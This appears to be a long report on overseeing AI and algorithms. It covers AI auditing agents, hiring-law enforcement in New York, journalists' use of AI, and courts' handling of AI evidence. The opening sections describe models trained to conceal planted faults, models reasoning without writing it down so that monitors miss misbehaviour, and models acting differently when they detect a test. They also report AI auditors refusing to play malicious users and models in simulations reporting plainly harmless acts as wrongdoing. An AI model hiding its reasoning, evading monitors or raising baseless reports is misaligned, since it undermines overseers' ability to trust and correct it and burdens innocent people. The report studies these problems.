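Agents are much better at testing for a specified behaviour than at finding an unknown one. This suits regulators, who often have a specific rule to check. Sheshadri and colleagues' success rates may be out of date, since they used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, as the investigator. But a planted fault may be easier to find than one that develops by accident.

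The results complicate the case for access to internals, because the best tool in *AuditBench* needed only outputs. It used a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read the target's internals helped with some models, but they did worse than ordinary chat on those with the strongest training against confession. One reason is that agents struggled to separate useful signals from noise. The experiment didn't test the stronger attacks and retraining that Casper and colleagues emphasise. It also doesn't show that public access is enough, because many chat services don't let users supply plain text for the model to continue.

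The agents produced many false leads that the success rates don't reflect. Each investigation ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any was right. If each successful investigation with the best tool contained one correct guess, about 6% of the guesses made with it were correct. Every model in the test had a planted fault, so the results don't show how often an agent would report a fault in a sound one. One tool altered the models' internals to make them more honest, but it led them to claim faults they didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

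AI auditors can also miss dangers because of their own safety training. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), existing auditors may refuse to play a malicious user or fail to draw out harmful behaviour, which makes the tested models look safer than they are.

Tests with Petri also revealed a problem for proposals to have AI report wrongdoing directly to courts or committees. In simulated companies, some models tried to report plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea.

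### Reading the records of AI agents

Tests before release can't cover everything an agent will encounter in use, so auditors also read its logs. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes an AI auditor that detected 81.5% of unsafe runs in a standard test and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe ones. Another version called on the AI auditor only when a set of rules marked an action as risky. After tuning, it detected 72.8% of unsafe runs, wrongly flagged 5.9% of safe ones, and processed less than a third as much text.

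If one run in 100 is unsafe, about one in 15 of the full audit's flags would be correct, compared with one in nine for the cheaper version. Which audit is better depends on how much harm an unsafe run could do. A bank might accept the full audit's extra false alarms to stop more unauthorised payments, while an agency checking routine letters probably wouldn't.

It also matters whether the auditor reads original records or reports about them. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain of six AI agents, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods in a shop. He planted an error at one step, such as a quantity that contradicted earlier figures, and asked an AI auditor to find that step. Each agent had filed a report that could name a suspected source of the error.

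In about 60% of cases in one set of runs, no agent named the true source of the error. In those cases, the auditor found the source only 4.1% of the time from the agents' reports, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five possible steps. It found the source 60.3% of the time from the original documents. The auditor also repeated false accusations. When an agent raised a false alarm in an error-free chain, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34.4% of cases when one model ran the chain and 62.6% when another did.

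Deleting the line that named a suspect raised accuracy from about 4% to 45.2% when the agents were wrong, but lowered it from 70.5% to 55.7% when they were right. On these figures, deleting the line improves overall accuracy if the agents are wrong more than about a quarter of the time. A regulator can avoid the trade-off by requiring firms to keep the original documents.

Logs often include the reasoning that an AI agent writes before it acts, and that evidence is becoming less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that let a monitor catch misbehaviour are weakening in tests of new models. In the technical report behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they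 expected.

Models can do more reasoning without writing anything down. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The best earlier model could solve only problems that would take about six minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that written reasoning will become a poorer guide as models grow more capable. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tries to counter with more realistic scenarios.

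Auditors will therefore have to rely more on logs of what an agent did. Those logs can show that a lender's agent refused an applicant after opening a certain file, but not why it refused.

### New York's law on hiring algorithms

Better audit methods help little if nobody carries out the audits. New York City's Local Law 144 was the world's first law to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer that uses such a tool in hiring or promotion must have had it audited for bias within the past year, publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

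The audits compare how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. If it selects 30% of one group and 27% of another, the ratio is 0.9. The audits don't cover discrimination by age or disability, and none of the listed duties requires a good result.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how New York City enforced its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

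According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reproduced on the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), DCWP had trouble identifying violations when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or publish an audit. From outside, an employer that hides its tool looks the same as one that has none. Job applicants often don't know that software has screened them, so they have little reason to complain.

The city promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCWP can't test a tool it doesn't know about, so automated testing would first require a register of the tools that employers use, with penalties for leaving one out. The city has the same difficulty with its own departments, because it relies on them to report which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026).

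Since January 2026, Illinois has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions as well as requiring notice, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). Because the law bans the outcome, an overseer has grounds to act on a biased tool even if the employer's paperwork is complete.

### Who pays the auditor

Under New York's law, the employer is responsible for the audit that DCWP requires, so the auditor may depend on the employer for its next contract. Employers can also look for a lenient auditor. If a biased tool has a 50% chance of passing any one audit, an employer that commissions three independent audits and publishes only the best has an 87.5% chance of a clean report.

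In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose safeguards for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from jobs in the industry. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. One option is for a regulator to charge every company a fee and choose the auditors itself. That would remove the auditors' incentive to please the client, but the regulator would need enough expertise to choose well.

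The auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation scheme and a non-profit "auditor of auditors", similar to the board that oversees company auditors in the United States. The non-profit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Auditors would also state how much confidence their work justifies, on a four-level scale. At the lowest level, which matches current best practice, they rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet do such an audit.

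Independence matters for audit tools too. Anthropic has used its own tool, Petri, to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, which had the best overall score in Petri's first published results, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Petri is open, so a rival or regulator can rerun the tests and change the scenarios, and AISI used an early version to help test Sonnet 4.5. But an outsider still needs access to the model the company actually runs, and a result may be out of date within weeks if the company changes that model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to expire when the conditions behind them no longer hold, with automated monitoring to detect the change.

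## Journalists and civil society groups as watchdogs

New York City's enforcement department could not find the employers that hid their hiring software. Journalists sometimes uncover concealed practices like this because insiders bring them documents that no inspector knew to ask for. But journalists have no legal powers, so they depend on regulators, courts or legislators to act on what they publish. Civil society groups work similarly and often campaign too. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, checks public claims, asks people to correct them, campaigns for wider reforms and builds AI tools that let small teams cover the internet.

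Governments can take years to act on what journalists uncover. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), a donor-funded network of nearly 300 journalists, published the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, in 2016. Governments have since recovered at least $1.3bn in taxes, according to ICIJ's *Ordinary Systems, Extraordinary Harm* (2026). An international task force was set up in response to this leak and a later one, and in 2025 a US military contractor pleaded guilty to tax evasion in one of its cases.

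Authorities sometimes respond to reporting faster. Lighthouse Reports' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists a Swedish welfare agency that shut down a discriminatory AI system, a Dutch court that suspended a visa refusal, and a British regulator that cut spyware companies off from phone networks. Newsrooms have a reason to claim credit for these outcomes, some of which might have happened anyway. The Dutch and British cases are better evidence of the reporting's influence than most, because the court and the regulator cited it.

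### How a leak becomes a story

The Panama Papers investigation took more than a year and involved millions of documents. Since then, ICIJ and its partners have automated parts of the work, but people still make most of the decisions.

Journalists and civil society groups begin by checking that the documents they obtain are real. When the Associated Press (AP) obtained more than 20,000 emails from Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company, reporters searched the phone numbers in them and compared the contents with public records. They asked three outside experts to authenticate a separate set of classified files (Kang, 2025, *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role in China's digital*). Documents from a public records request are easier to authenticate, but the agency may have left some out.

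Software then turns scans and photographs into text that reporters can search. ICIJ and the German broadcaster NDR needed to do this for the Damascus Dossier, a leak from the security services of Syria's former president, Bashar al-Assad. The leak included photographs of people who had died in detention, many with a white label added to the image. *The Damascus Dossier*, published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, describes how a technical team extracted the labels from about 100,000 files, many of them duplicates. One program looked for white rectangles and cropped them, and another read the Arabic text. The second worked badly until the team switched off its language correction, which had been turning prisoner numbers into likely words. Investigators could correct the results by hand, and they saw a full photograph only if they chose to open it. The team did all the processing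 on machines it controlled.

Reporters then have to find the few useful pages. ICIJ has grouped similar documents into clusters since at least 2018, so that reporters can discard a whole group at once, and it trains software on the documents they have already sorted. ICIJ's *How machine learning is revolutionizing journalism* (2018) describes the method. A newer tool looks for passports, which often reveal who owns an offshore company. Searches for words such as "place of birth" missed badly scanned passports and returned many other documents.

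GIJN's *Passports Are Key to Uncovering Offshore Secrecy* describes an investigation in which ICIJ began with more than 110,000 documents. About 75,000 contained images, and the tool flagged about 1,000 of those images as passports. Journalists reviewed each flagged image three times and ended up with about 500 different passports. ICIJ estimates that the tool finds every passport and that 86% of its flags are correct. The first estimate comes from a test set, so the tool could still miss an unusual passport in a new leak. ICIJ hasn't released the model, because an attacker might be able to work out whose passports it was trained on.

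### Matching names to people

A name in a leak is useful only if reporters know whose it is. Entity matching means deciding whether two records refer to the same person or company. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tested matching software on 755,540 pairs of records from sanctions lists, company registers and similar sources. One pair, from Pakistan's list of banned persons, described two men called Khalid Mehmood. A rule-based program that relied heavily on names gave the pair a match score of 0.98 out of 1, although the men had different fathers and identity numbers.

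About 16% of the matches this program declared were wrong, compared with about 1% for a small language model that a newsroom could run on its own computer. But 77% of the pairs in the test were real matches, whereas a reporter who compares a list of politicians with the names in a leak will mostly find different people with similar names. If only one pair in ten were a real match and both programs kept the same error rates on matching and non-matching pairs, a much larger share of their declared matches would be wrong.

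| Method | Wrong matches in the test | Wrong matches if one pair in ten is real |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 16% | 85% |
| Small language model | 1% | 30% |

The language model is much better at matching records, but a newsroom that published the model's matches without checking them could accuse dozens of innocent people of hiding money. Reporters therefore look for a second detail, such as a date of birth or an address, before they treat two records as belonging to the same person.

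### What people still check by hand

The main figures in the Damascus Dossier came from manual work. According to ICIJ's *Inside the Damascus Dossier*, the data team counted detainee numbers in the folder names by hand and found more than 10,200 bodies in 33,000 photographs. Twelve journalists then examined a random sample of 540 photographs, using a questionnaire designed with a forensic expert. A different journalist checked each answer, and a third check settled any disagreements.

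Nearly three-quarters of the bodies in the sample showed signs of starvation. With 540 photographs, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points at the 98% confidence level ICIJ used. The sample has a small weakness because ICIJ drew photographs rather than bodies. There were about three photographs per body, so people photographed more often count for more.

Arabic speakers also checked the names that software had read and translated. The journalists compiled more than 1,500 names of people who had been arrested or had died. NDR gave the lists to the UN body that searches for Syria's missing and to three other organisations.

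In the final legal review, a lawyer checks what evidence would support each damaging statement in court, and reporters give the people they accuse a chance to reply. A connection suggested by software won't help the newsroom's defence unless someone can produce the document that supports it.

### How often language models get documents wrong

Reporters now also ask language models questions about a set of documents, instead of searching them for keywords. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested three such tools on 300 articles, court papers and studies about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States, and checked 40 answers sentence by sentence.

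Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one statement that the documents did not support. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini, but 13% for NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites a passage for its statements. The sample was small. If all three tools were equally reliable, NotebookLM would do this well by chance about 7% of the time. The tools date from mid-2025, and current models may do better.

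The kind of mistake matters more to a newsroom than the exact error rate. The tools rarely got names or numbers wrong, but they presented one senator's opinion as fact and claimed that a document was meant for lawyers when nothing in it suggested this. A reporter who checks only names, dates and figures would miss these errors, and stating an allegation as fact can lead to a libel case.

Confidential leaks add a further constraint, because many newsrooms won't send them to an outside company's servers. Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert (2025), in *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom*, tested small language models on a laptop. Two searched 292 documents about Donald Trump's golf course in Scotland, but a third needed more memory than the laptop had. Each run took two to three hours. Qwen 3 14B, the most reliable model overall, linked 98% of its claims to a passage that supported them. But when it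 merged its findings into a final report, it added two severe errors and a citation that led nowhere. Errors from earlier stages also remained, because nothing in the system corrected them.

Even a 2% error rate is too high for unchecked publication, because a story that used 20 such claims would have about a one in three chance of containing at least one without support. Checking 200 claims against their cited passages would take ten hours at three minutes each, compared with the 97 hours a reporter would need to read 292 documents at 20 minutes each. But checking citations doesn't reveal what the models overlooked, and in this test they concentrated on building plans and permits and neglected other material in the files. Reporters would have to read a random sample of the remaining documents to estimate how much the models had missed.

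The results can be worse when the AI isn't working from a fixed set of documents. *Journalism in the Age of AI*, by Lewis, Zamith and Dodds, describes a BBC test from early 2025 in which chatbots answered questions about the news with access to the BBC's website. More than half of the answers had significant problems, and 13% included quotations that were altered or apparently invented.

### Investigations that used AI

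A record eight winners and finalists of the 2026 Pulitzer Prizes, the main American awards for journalism, disclosed that they had used AI. According to The Decoder's *This year's Pulitzer Prizes saw a record number of winners disclose AI*, they mainly used it to search large sets of documents. The Wall Street Journal had a model summarise thousands of public documents about floods in Texas. New York Times reporters instead classified the US securities regulator's cryptocurrency cases themselves, then used GPT-5 to check their work. With this approach, a mistake by the model wastes some of the reporters' time, but it reaches readers only if the reporters accept it.

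AP used a language model to search tens of thousands of documents for its investigation into Chinese surveillance. The investigation found that American companies, above all IBM, had largely designed and built China's surveillance system. IBM said it had complied with all laws and export controls. The model probably saved AP a great deal of reading, but the investigation still took three years and more than 100 sources, and Kang doesn't mention AI when describing how the reporters did it.

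AI contributed more to the idea for a story at CalMatters, a news organisation that covers California politics. Its Digital Democracy database collects the legislature's records, and a model looks for unusual patterns in them and sends tips to reporters. Editors marked which tips were newsworthy, and developers retrained the model on their answers, according to GIJN. One tip concerned legislators who let bills fail by not voting. In the database, which held more than a million votes, reporters found that Democrats voted "no" less than 1% of the time (CalMatters, 2024).

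Reporters then spent months on the story, partly because the data didn't show why a member had missed a vote. The legislature's website records every missed vote the same way, LAist notes, whether the member was ill or avoiding a decision. Ryan Sabalow, a reporter on the project, told the National Press Foundation that journalists still need sources who know what happened behind the scenes.

Legislators called for change after the story, and GIJN credits it with changing their behaviour. But almost no legislators voted "no" in 2025, according to CalMatters' *California lawmakers who vote no*, which names three Democrats who regularly did. Legislators also killed bills on lobbying transparency, CalMatters' *What are they trying to hide?* reports. CalMatters had wanted to add every lobbyist's letter about a bill to its database. People monitored by an AI tool can defeat it by withholding the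 records it needs.

### Watching from satellites

Satellite images are harder to withhold, because the company or ministry under investigation doesn't produce them. *AI Applications in Investigative Journalism* (2026), a review of 44 studies by the Center for News, Technology & Innovation, gives several examples of journalists using them. The Ukrainian outlet Texty trained software to recognise the cratered ground that illegal amber mining leaves. The New York Times used similar methods to find craters in southern Gaza that matched 2,000-pound bombs.

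A tool that searches satellite images can be useful even if most of its flags are wrong. Suppose a newsroom divides a region into 200,000 image squares, 100 of which contain an illegal mine. Software that finds 90% of the mines and wrongly flags 1% of the other squares would produce about 2,090 flags, of which only 90 would be right. A reporter who spent two minutes on each flag would finish in about 70 hours, while checking every square would take more than 6,600. A wrong flag takes the reporter two minutes to dismiss and does little harm if nobody publishes it unchecked, whereas a wrong flag in a tax system can lead to an audit or a delayed refund for an innocent person.

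An image can show that someone cleared a forest or dug a pit, but not who did it or whether they had a permit. Journalists in Southeast Asia therefore worked with scientists to overlay signs of deforestation in protected areas on land registers and maps of company concessions. An authority needs to link the damage to whoever is responsible before it can punish anyone. Fieldwork is often needed to confirm that link, since a concession map may be out of date and an illegal logger may work on another company's land.

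Newsrooms also depend on the companies that sell them satellite images. During the US-Israeli war with Iran, Planet Labs restricted its images at the request of the US government, which cited operational security. The company then released images case by case, which made it harder for journalists to document strikes. An independent watchdog could lose most of its evidence if one supplier restricts access.

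### Getting data from platforms

Large online platforms hold most of the evidence about what their algorithms do. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders a legal way to get some of it from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Researchers who study systemic risks, such as illegal content or harm to children, can ask a platform for data that is already public. Vetted researchers can also request internal data.

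To get a platform's internal data, a researcher must first consider whether public data would be enough, then apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, which examines the request and passes it to the platform. This route opened on 29 October 2025 (RPC, *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules*, 2026). By 19 May 2026 coordinators had received 49 applications, mostly for social media data (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). Nobody had yet obtained data (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). One early request was rejected, and Goanta and Iamnitchi described their failure in *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) to help later applicants.

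The Commission has done more to enforce access to public data. It has opened several proceedings, accepted commitments from the online marketplace AliExpress, and fined X in its first non-compliance decision. These cases give platforms a reason to cooperate, but they don't show how the Commission will respond if a platform resists a request for internal data.

The law is also designed for researchers. Non-profit organisations can qualify for public data, but a reporter would probably need an academic partner and several months to obtain non-public data. Some journalists instead test platforms directly. Researchers working with the Dutch magazine De Groene Amsterdammer created fake TikTok accounts and used an image-interpreting AI model to imitate a user's behaviour. CNTI reports that TikTok inferred the user's interests within seconds and began promoting content about eating disorders within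 minutes.

This is a black-box audit, with the same limits as one run by a regulator. The fake accounts showed what the platform can do to a user, but only internal data could show how many real teenagers it happens to. A platform can also block accounts it recognises as fake, or programs that copy its public pages, and its terms of use may give it grounds to sue. A regulator with legal powers of access doesn't face that risk.

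### When accusations become cheap

AI also makes it easier to invent a story. In 2025 Wired published an article about couples who married in virtual worlds. Neither the couples nor the official quoted in it existed, and the freelance writer's name, "Margaux Blanchard", was a pseudonym. Lewis and colleagues describe the article as AI-generated fiction that was convincing enough to deceive editors who know technology well.

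The same technology could produce false tips about companies and officials. Suppose a newsroom receives 100 tips a month, of which 10 are true, and can check 50. If it chooses at random, it finds five real stories on average. Now suppose AI raises the number of tips to 1,000 and also helps more honest people come forward, so that 20 are true. With the same staff, the newsroom would find only one on average. Regulators that rely on complaints would face the same problem, and a guilty company could point to the false accusations to discredit the true one.

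Software that ranks tips can help, but not if it rewards clear writing and detail, which AI can easily produce. It is better to favour tips that contain something a reporter can check elsewhere, such as an invoice number, a company filing or the phone numbers that AP looked up. This may push down tips from a nurse or a clerk who saw something wrong but has no documents, so a newsroom that wants to hear from such people still needs reporters with time to call them back.

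## Courts and machine-made evidence

Courts oversee firms and agencies directly, and have struck down several government algorithms, but they also test what other overseers find. A regulator that fines a company, or a newspaper that a company sues for libel, may have to convince a judge. A competition authority can lose a cartel case on appeal if its evidence doesn't hold up.

Courts can become the slowest step in oversight now that anyone with a chatbot can draft a lawsuit. In the United States, only Congress can create more permanent federal judgeships, and busy federal courts can't refuse cases wholesale, as Shah and Levy point out in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026).

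### More lawsuits without lawyers

Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, leaving out those that prisoners brought.

| Measure | Before | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with a self-represented party | about 11% | 16.8% (2025) |
| Such cases filed per year | 23,210 | 41,490 (2025) |
| Docket entries in the first 180 days of each such case | 16.9 | 23.3 (mid-2025) |
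| Complaints containing AI-written text | 1% (2023) | 18% (early 2026) |

A docket entry is a motion, a response, an order or another recorded step, so each one takes up some of the court's time. With more cases and more entries in each, the total number of entries per court rose by 158%. The cases closed no faster than before.

Chatbots became available to everyone at once, which makes it hard to prove that they caused the increase in self-representation. In *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) used prisoners as a comparison, since they also file without lawyers but generally can't use a chatbot. Self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more outside prison than inside, or 5.7 points after allowing for an earlier upward trend. The comparison is imperfect because prisoners bring different kinds of case. But the growth is also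 concentrated in areas where drafting is most of the work, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and is almost absent in patent disputes.

AI seems to help people file lawsuits more than it helps them win. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, measured signs of AI drafting in self-represented plaintiffs' complaints. Complaints with strong signs cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. AI may encourage people with weak claims to sue, or it may produce polished complaints that lack a necessary fact.

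People whom an insurer's software has wrongly refused benefit if AI helps them sue without a lawyer. But judges also have to read the weak complaints that AI helps people file. Federal judges have called the rise in such lawsuits an "existential threat" while acknowledging that AI could improve access to justice, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*.

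### Invented citations

Language models sometimes cite cases that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions about such citations. It reached 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American, on 10 October 2026, according to the software company Vaquill (2026). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The list leaves out fake citations that no court has ruled on (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*), so the real number is higher.

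Lawyers make the same mistake. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society looked at 114 such cases and found that about 90% of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer. Most law firms are small, so this doesn't show that lawyers at small firms are more careless.

In England and Wales, journalists found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a mother's interviews into a statement that would make the judge weep and secure the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal left the sentence in place but said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way.

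Software can look up whether a cited case exists, and Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, offers free tools for this. It is harder to notice that a real case doesn't support the argument. One American state's court rules now require filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). This requirement moves some of the checking back to filers who saved time by using AI.

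### What courts use

Courts have had most success with software in mass claims, where thousands of people bring nearly the same case.

| Tool | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| OLGA, Stuttgart's higher regional court | Sorts appeals over diesel emissions by their facts and arguments | Judges decide each appeal |
| Frauke, Frankfurt's local court | Extracts details such as the flight and the delay from air passengers' claims, and offers passages from earlier judgments | Judges decide the claim and choose the passages |
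| Victor, Brazil's Supreme Court | Matches appeals to legal questions the court has already marked as important | Staff and judges check the match and decide |
| AI arbitrator, American Arbitration Association | Analyses the documents in a construction dispute and drafts an award | A human arbitrator revises and signs it |

IBM, which developed OLGA with the court, expected it to cut processing time by at least half. Brazil's Supreme Court said Victor took five seconds to do a task that took its staff 44 minutes. Both figures come from the systems' own developers and users, and Victor's covers only the sorting, a small part of deciding an appeal. Frauke began as a prototype, and a prototype can't show how much time judges save in daily use.

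Air passengers' claims suit this approach because EU law fixes the compensation at €250 to €600, so most cases depend on a few facts. But a rise in claims can cancel out the time saved. If a court spends an hour on each of 10,000 claims a year, software that halves that time saves 5,000 hours. If AI then helps passengers file 20,000 claims a year, the court again spends 10,000 hours on them.

Research and drafting assistants need closer checking. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found errors in 17% to 33% of answers from specialised legal research tools. Those tools are now old, but Zhang and colleagues report that in an October 2026 test of AI agents on complex legal tasks, the leading model fully passed only about a quarter. Judges in England and Wales may use Copilot but remain personally responsible for what they issue. *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal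 Technology* (Pemberton, 2026) reports that American judges took a similar view at a conference held by the legal software company Everlaw, preferring practical safeguards in judges' offices to blanket bans.

AI arbitration gives software the largest role, because the software proposes the outcome. The parties must agree to use it, which is a real safeguard between two construction companies but a weak one for a consumer who accepts it in the small print. It also can't take over much of the courts' oversight work. An arbitrator can settle who pays for a late building, but a ministry's unlawful decision needs a public ruling that binds the ministry in future cases.

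### A risk score offered as proof

Suppose a regulator sues a lender for misleading customers, and its evidence includes a fraud score of 92 out of 100 that a model gave the lender. If an expert witness relies on that score in an American federal court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the regulator to show that the testimony, more likely than not, will help the court, rests on sufficient data, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case.

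If the regulator instead called an analyst who ran the program but did not know how it worked, it would be unclear whether Rule 702 applied. The older rule on authenticating a computer process sets a much lower threshold. Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by requiring a party that offers AI output without an expert to meet Rule 702's four requirements. Furman (2026), the judge who chairs the committee that drafts these rules, sets out the latest version in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*.

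Under the draft, the regulator would ordinarily still need an expert to explain how the system produced the score, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The regulator would also have to give the lender reasonable notice. The committee's explanatory note lists what the judge should consider, and the lender could base its questions on that list.

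| What the judge would consider | What the lender might ask |
|---|---|
| Whether the training data represents the population in the case | Did the model learn only from large banks? |
| Whether tests resembled the case | Has anyone tested it on a lender of this size? |
| What records the system keeps, and whether the result can be reproduced | Would the same data give 92 again today? |
| Whether independent evaluators and the other side have access | Can the lender's own expert run the model? |
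| Whether the other side knows how and why the process works | Which of the lender's actions raised the score? |

Reproducibility is a problem for AI-generated evidence. In a New York inheritance case, an expert used Copilot to check a calculation of damages. The judge put the same question to Copilot on different computers and got slightly different sums. A Washington State court excluded a video that AI had enhanced. Both courts found no general acceptance of such evidence among experts, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025).

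The draft note says that judges should usually reject a process that nobody can explain, though proof of a low error rate could justify accepting it. That seems right for a machine that measures blood alcohol. But when violations are rare, a score that predicts wrongdoing can have a low error rate and still flag many honest people. In the earlier example of a million filings, the better precision figure was 62%. If a court accepted those flags as sufficient proof, it would rule against 38 honest filers for every 100 flags. Those filers would struggle to defend themselves, because a score based on resemblance to past offenders gives them no specific accusation to rebut.

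### What the defence may inspect

A regulator can avoid these arguments by using the score only to choose which lender to investigate and proving the case from emails and loan files. This is also better practice, but the lender then can't rely on the questions in the table, because Rule 707 would apply only to AI output offered at trial. American defendants can rarely find out why prosecutors chose them. Since 1996 the Supreme Court has required defendants who allege discriminatory selection to produce some evidence of it before they can get the prosecutors' records, and that evidence may be in the software.

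Courts have disagreed about secret software that affects the outcome of a case. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld a prison sentence after the judge had seen a commercial risk score whose formula the company wouldn't disclose, but it required warnings about the score's limits in future cases. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the defence in a murder case must get access to the source code of DNA-matching software, under a confidentiality order.

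The New Jersey approach would suit regulators' software too. The lender's expert could examine and test the model but couldn't tell the lender which signals raise a score. The defence could then find a bias or a bug, and the regulator would lose little. Rule 707 alone wouldn't guarantee such access, however, because many regulators first decide cases at their own hearings, which generally don't have to follow the federal rules of evidence.

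### Why Rule 707 has stalled

The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer. Public comment ended in February 2026. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules on expert testimony already handle sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Others feared the rule would encourage parties to offer AI output without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that the current rules already allow this, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

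The two sides also disagree about whether the problem exists yet. In testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), one witness reported finding no case in which a party offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association say that AI evidence without expert testimony is already appearing, especially in criminal trials. Both can be right, because much forensic software isn't generative. National Law Review reports that courts have admitted AI forensic tools under general rules on relevance and authenticity, without a true reliability hearing.

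In May 2026 the committee revised the proposal but decided to hear from technical experts that autumn before publishing it again. The rule could not take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026). By the autumn, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

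### Recordings that may be fake

Overseers often depend on insiders' recordings and documents, which AI can now forge. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Shira Anderson, a policy counsel at OpenAI, told a committee in October 2026 that she doesn't believe a scientific method for detecting AI images will exist. Courts have seen few disputes so far. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey, 15 said someone had challenged a recording or photograph as a deepfake, but that doesn't include fakes nobody noticed. In Texas, prosecutors charged a person based on an informant's fabricated recording, though nobody has established that AI produced it.

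Furman describes a draft rule that the committee is keeping in reserve. A party who calls an item a deepfake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The side offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. The first step prevents a guilty company from delaying a case by calling every recording fake. The second could hurt a whistleblower who recorded a meeting on a phone and no longer has the original file, because testimony from someone who was there would not ordinarily be enough.

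### Unequal sides

Rule 707 would apply equally to both sides, which may be unfair. The law firm Steptoe gives the example of a fraud defendant who offers an AI forensic accounting report to show that the government's theory doesn't match the financial data. A large company would hire an accountant to present the report, but a defendant who used AI because an accountant cost too much would ordinarily still need an expert. Courts could reduce the problem by paying for the expert, or by accepting independent tests of widely used accounting tools as the "other proof" that the draft allows.

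AI helps poorer parties most with reviewing evidence. Police body cameras can produce 30 hours of footage in one case. Public defenders can now buy software that transcribes it, so a lawyer can search for the moment of arrest instead of watching everything. Prosecutors can use similar tools, and the police may have software that drafts reports from the same footage. The defence therefore needs the original recording as well as the report, to check for anything the draft left out.

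The best lawyers have not become cheaper. Zhang and colleagues report that the largest American law firms increased their revenue by 13% in 2025 while billing almost no more hours, and that firms with lower revenue per lawyer were further ahead in using AI. AI may therefore narrow the gap between the best lawyers and others in routine work but leave it wide in the complicated cases that regulators bring against large firms.

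### Faster judgments and human reasons

Court delay is a serious injustice. A traveller owed €400 may give up after waiting two years, and a firm that breaks the rules can keep its profits while the case is pending. If software could decide simple cases correctly within a week, many people would get a remedy that they are legally owed but don't now receive.

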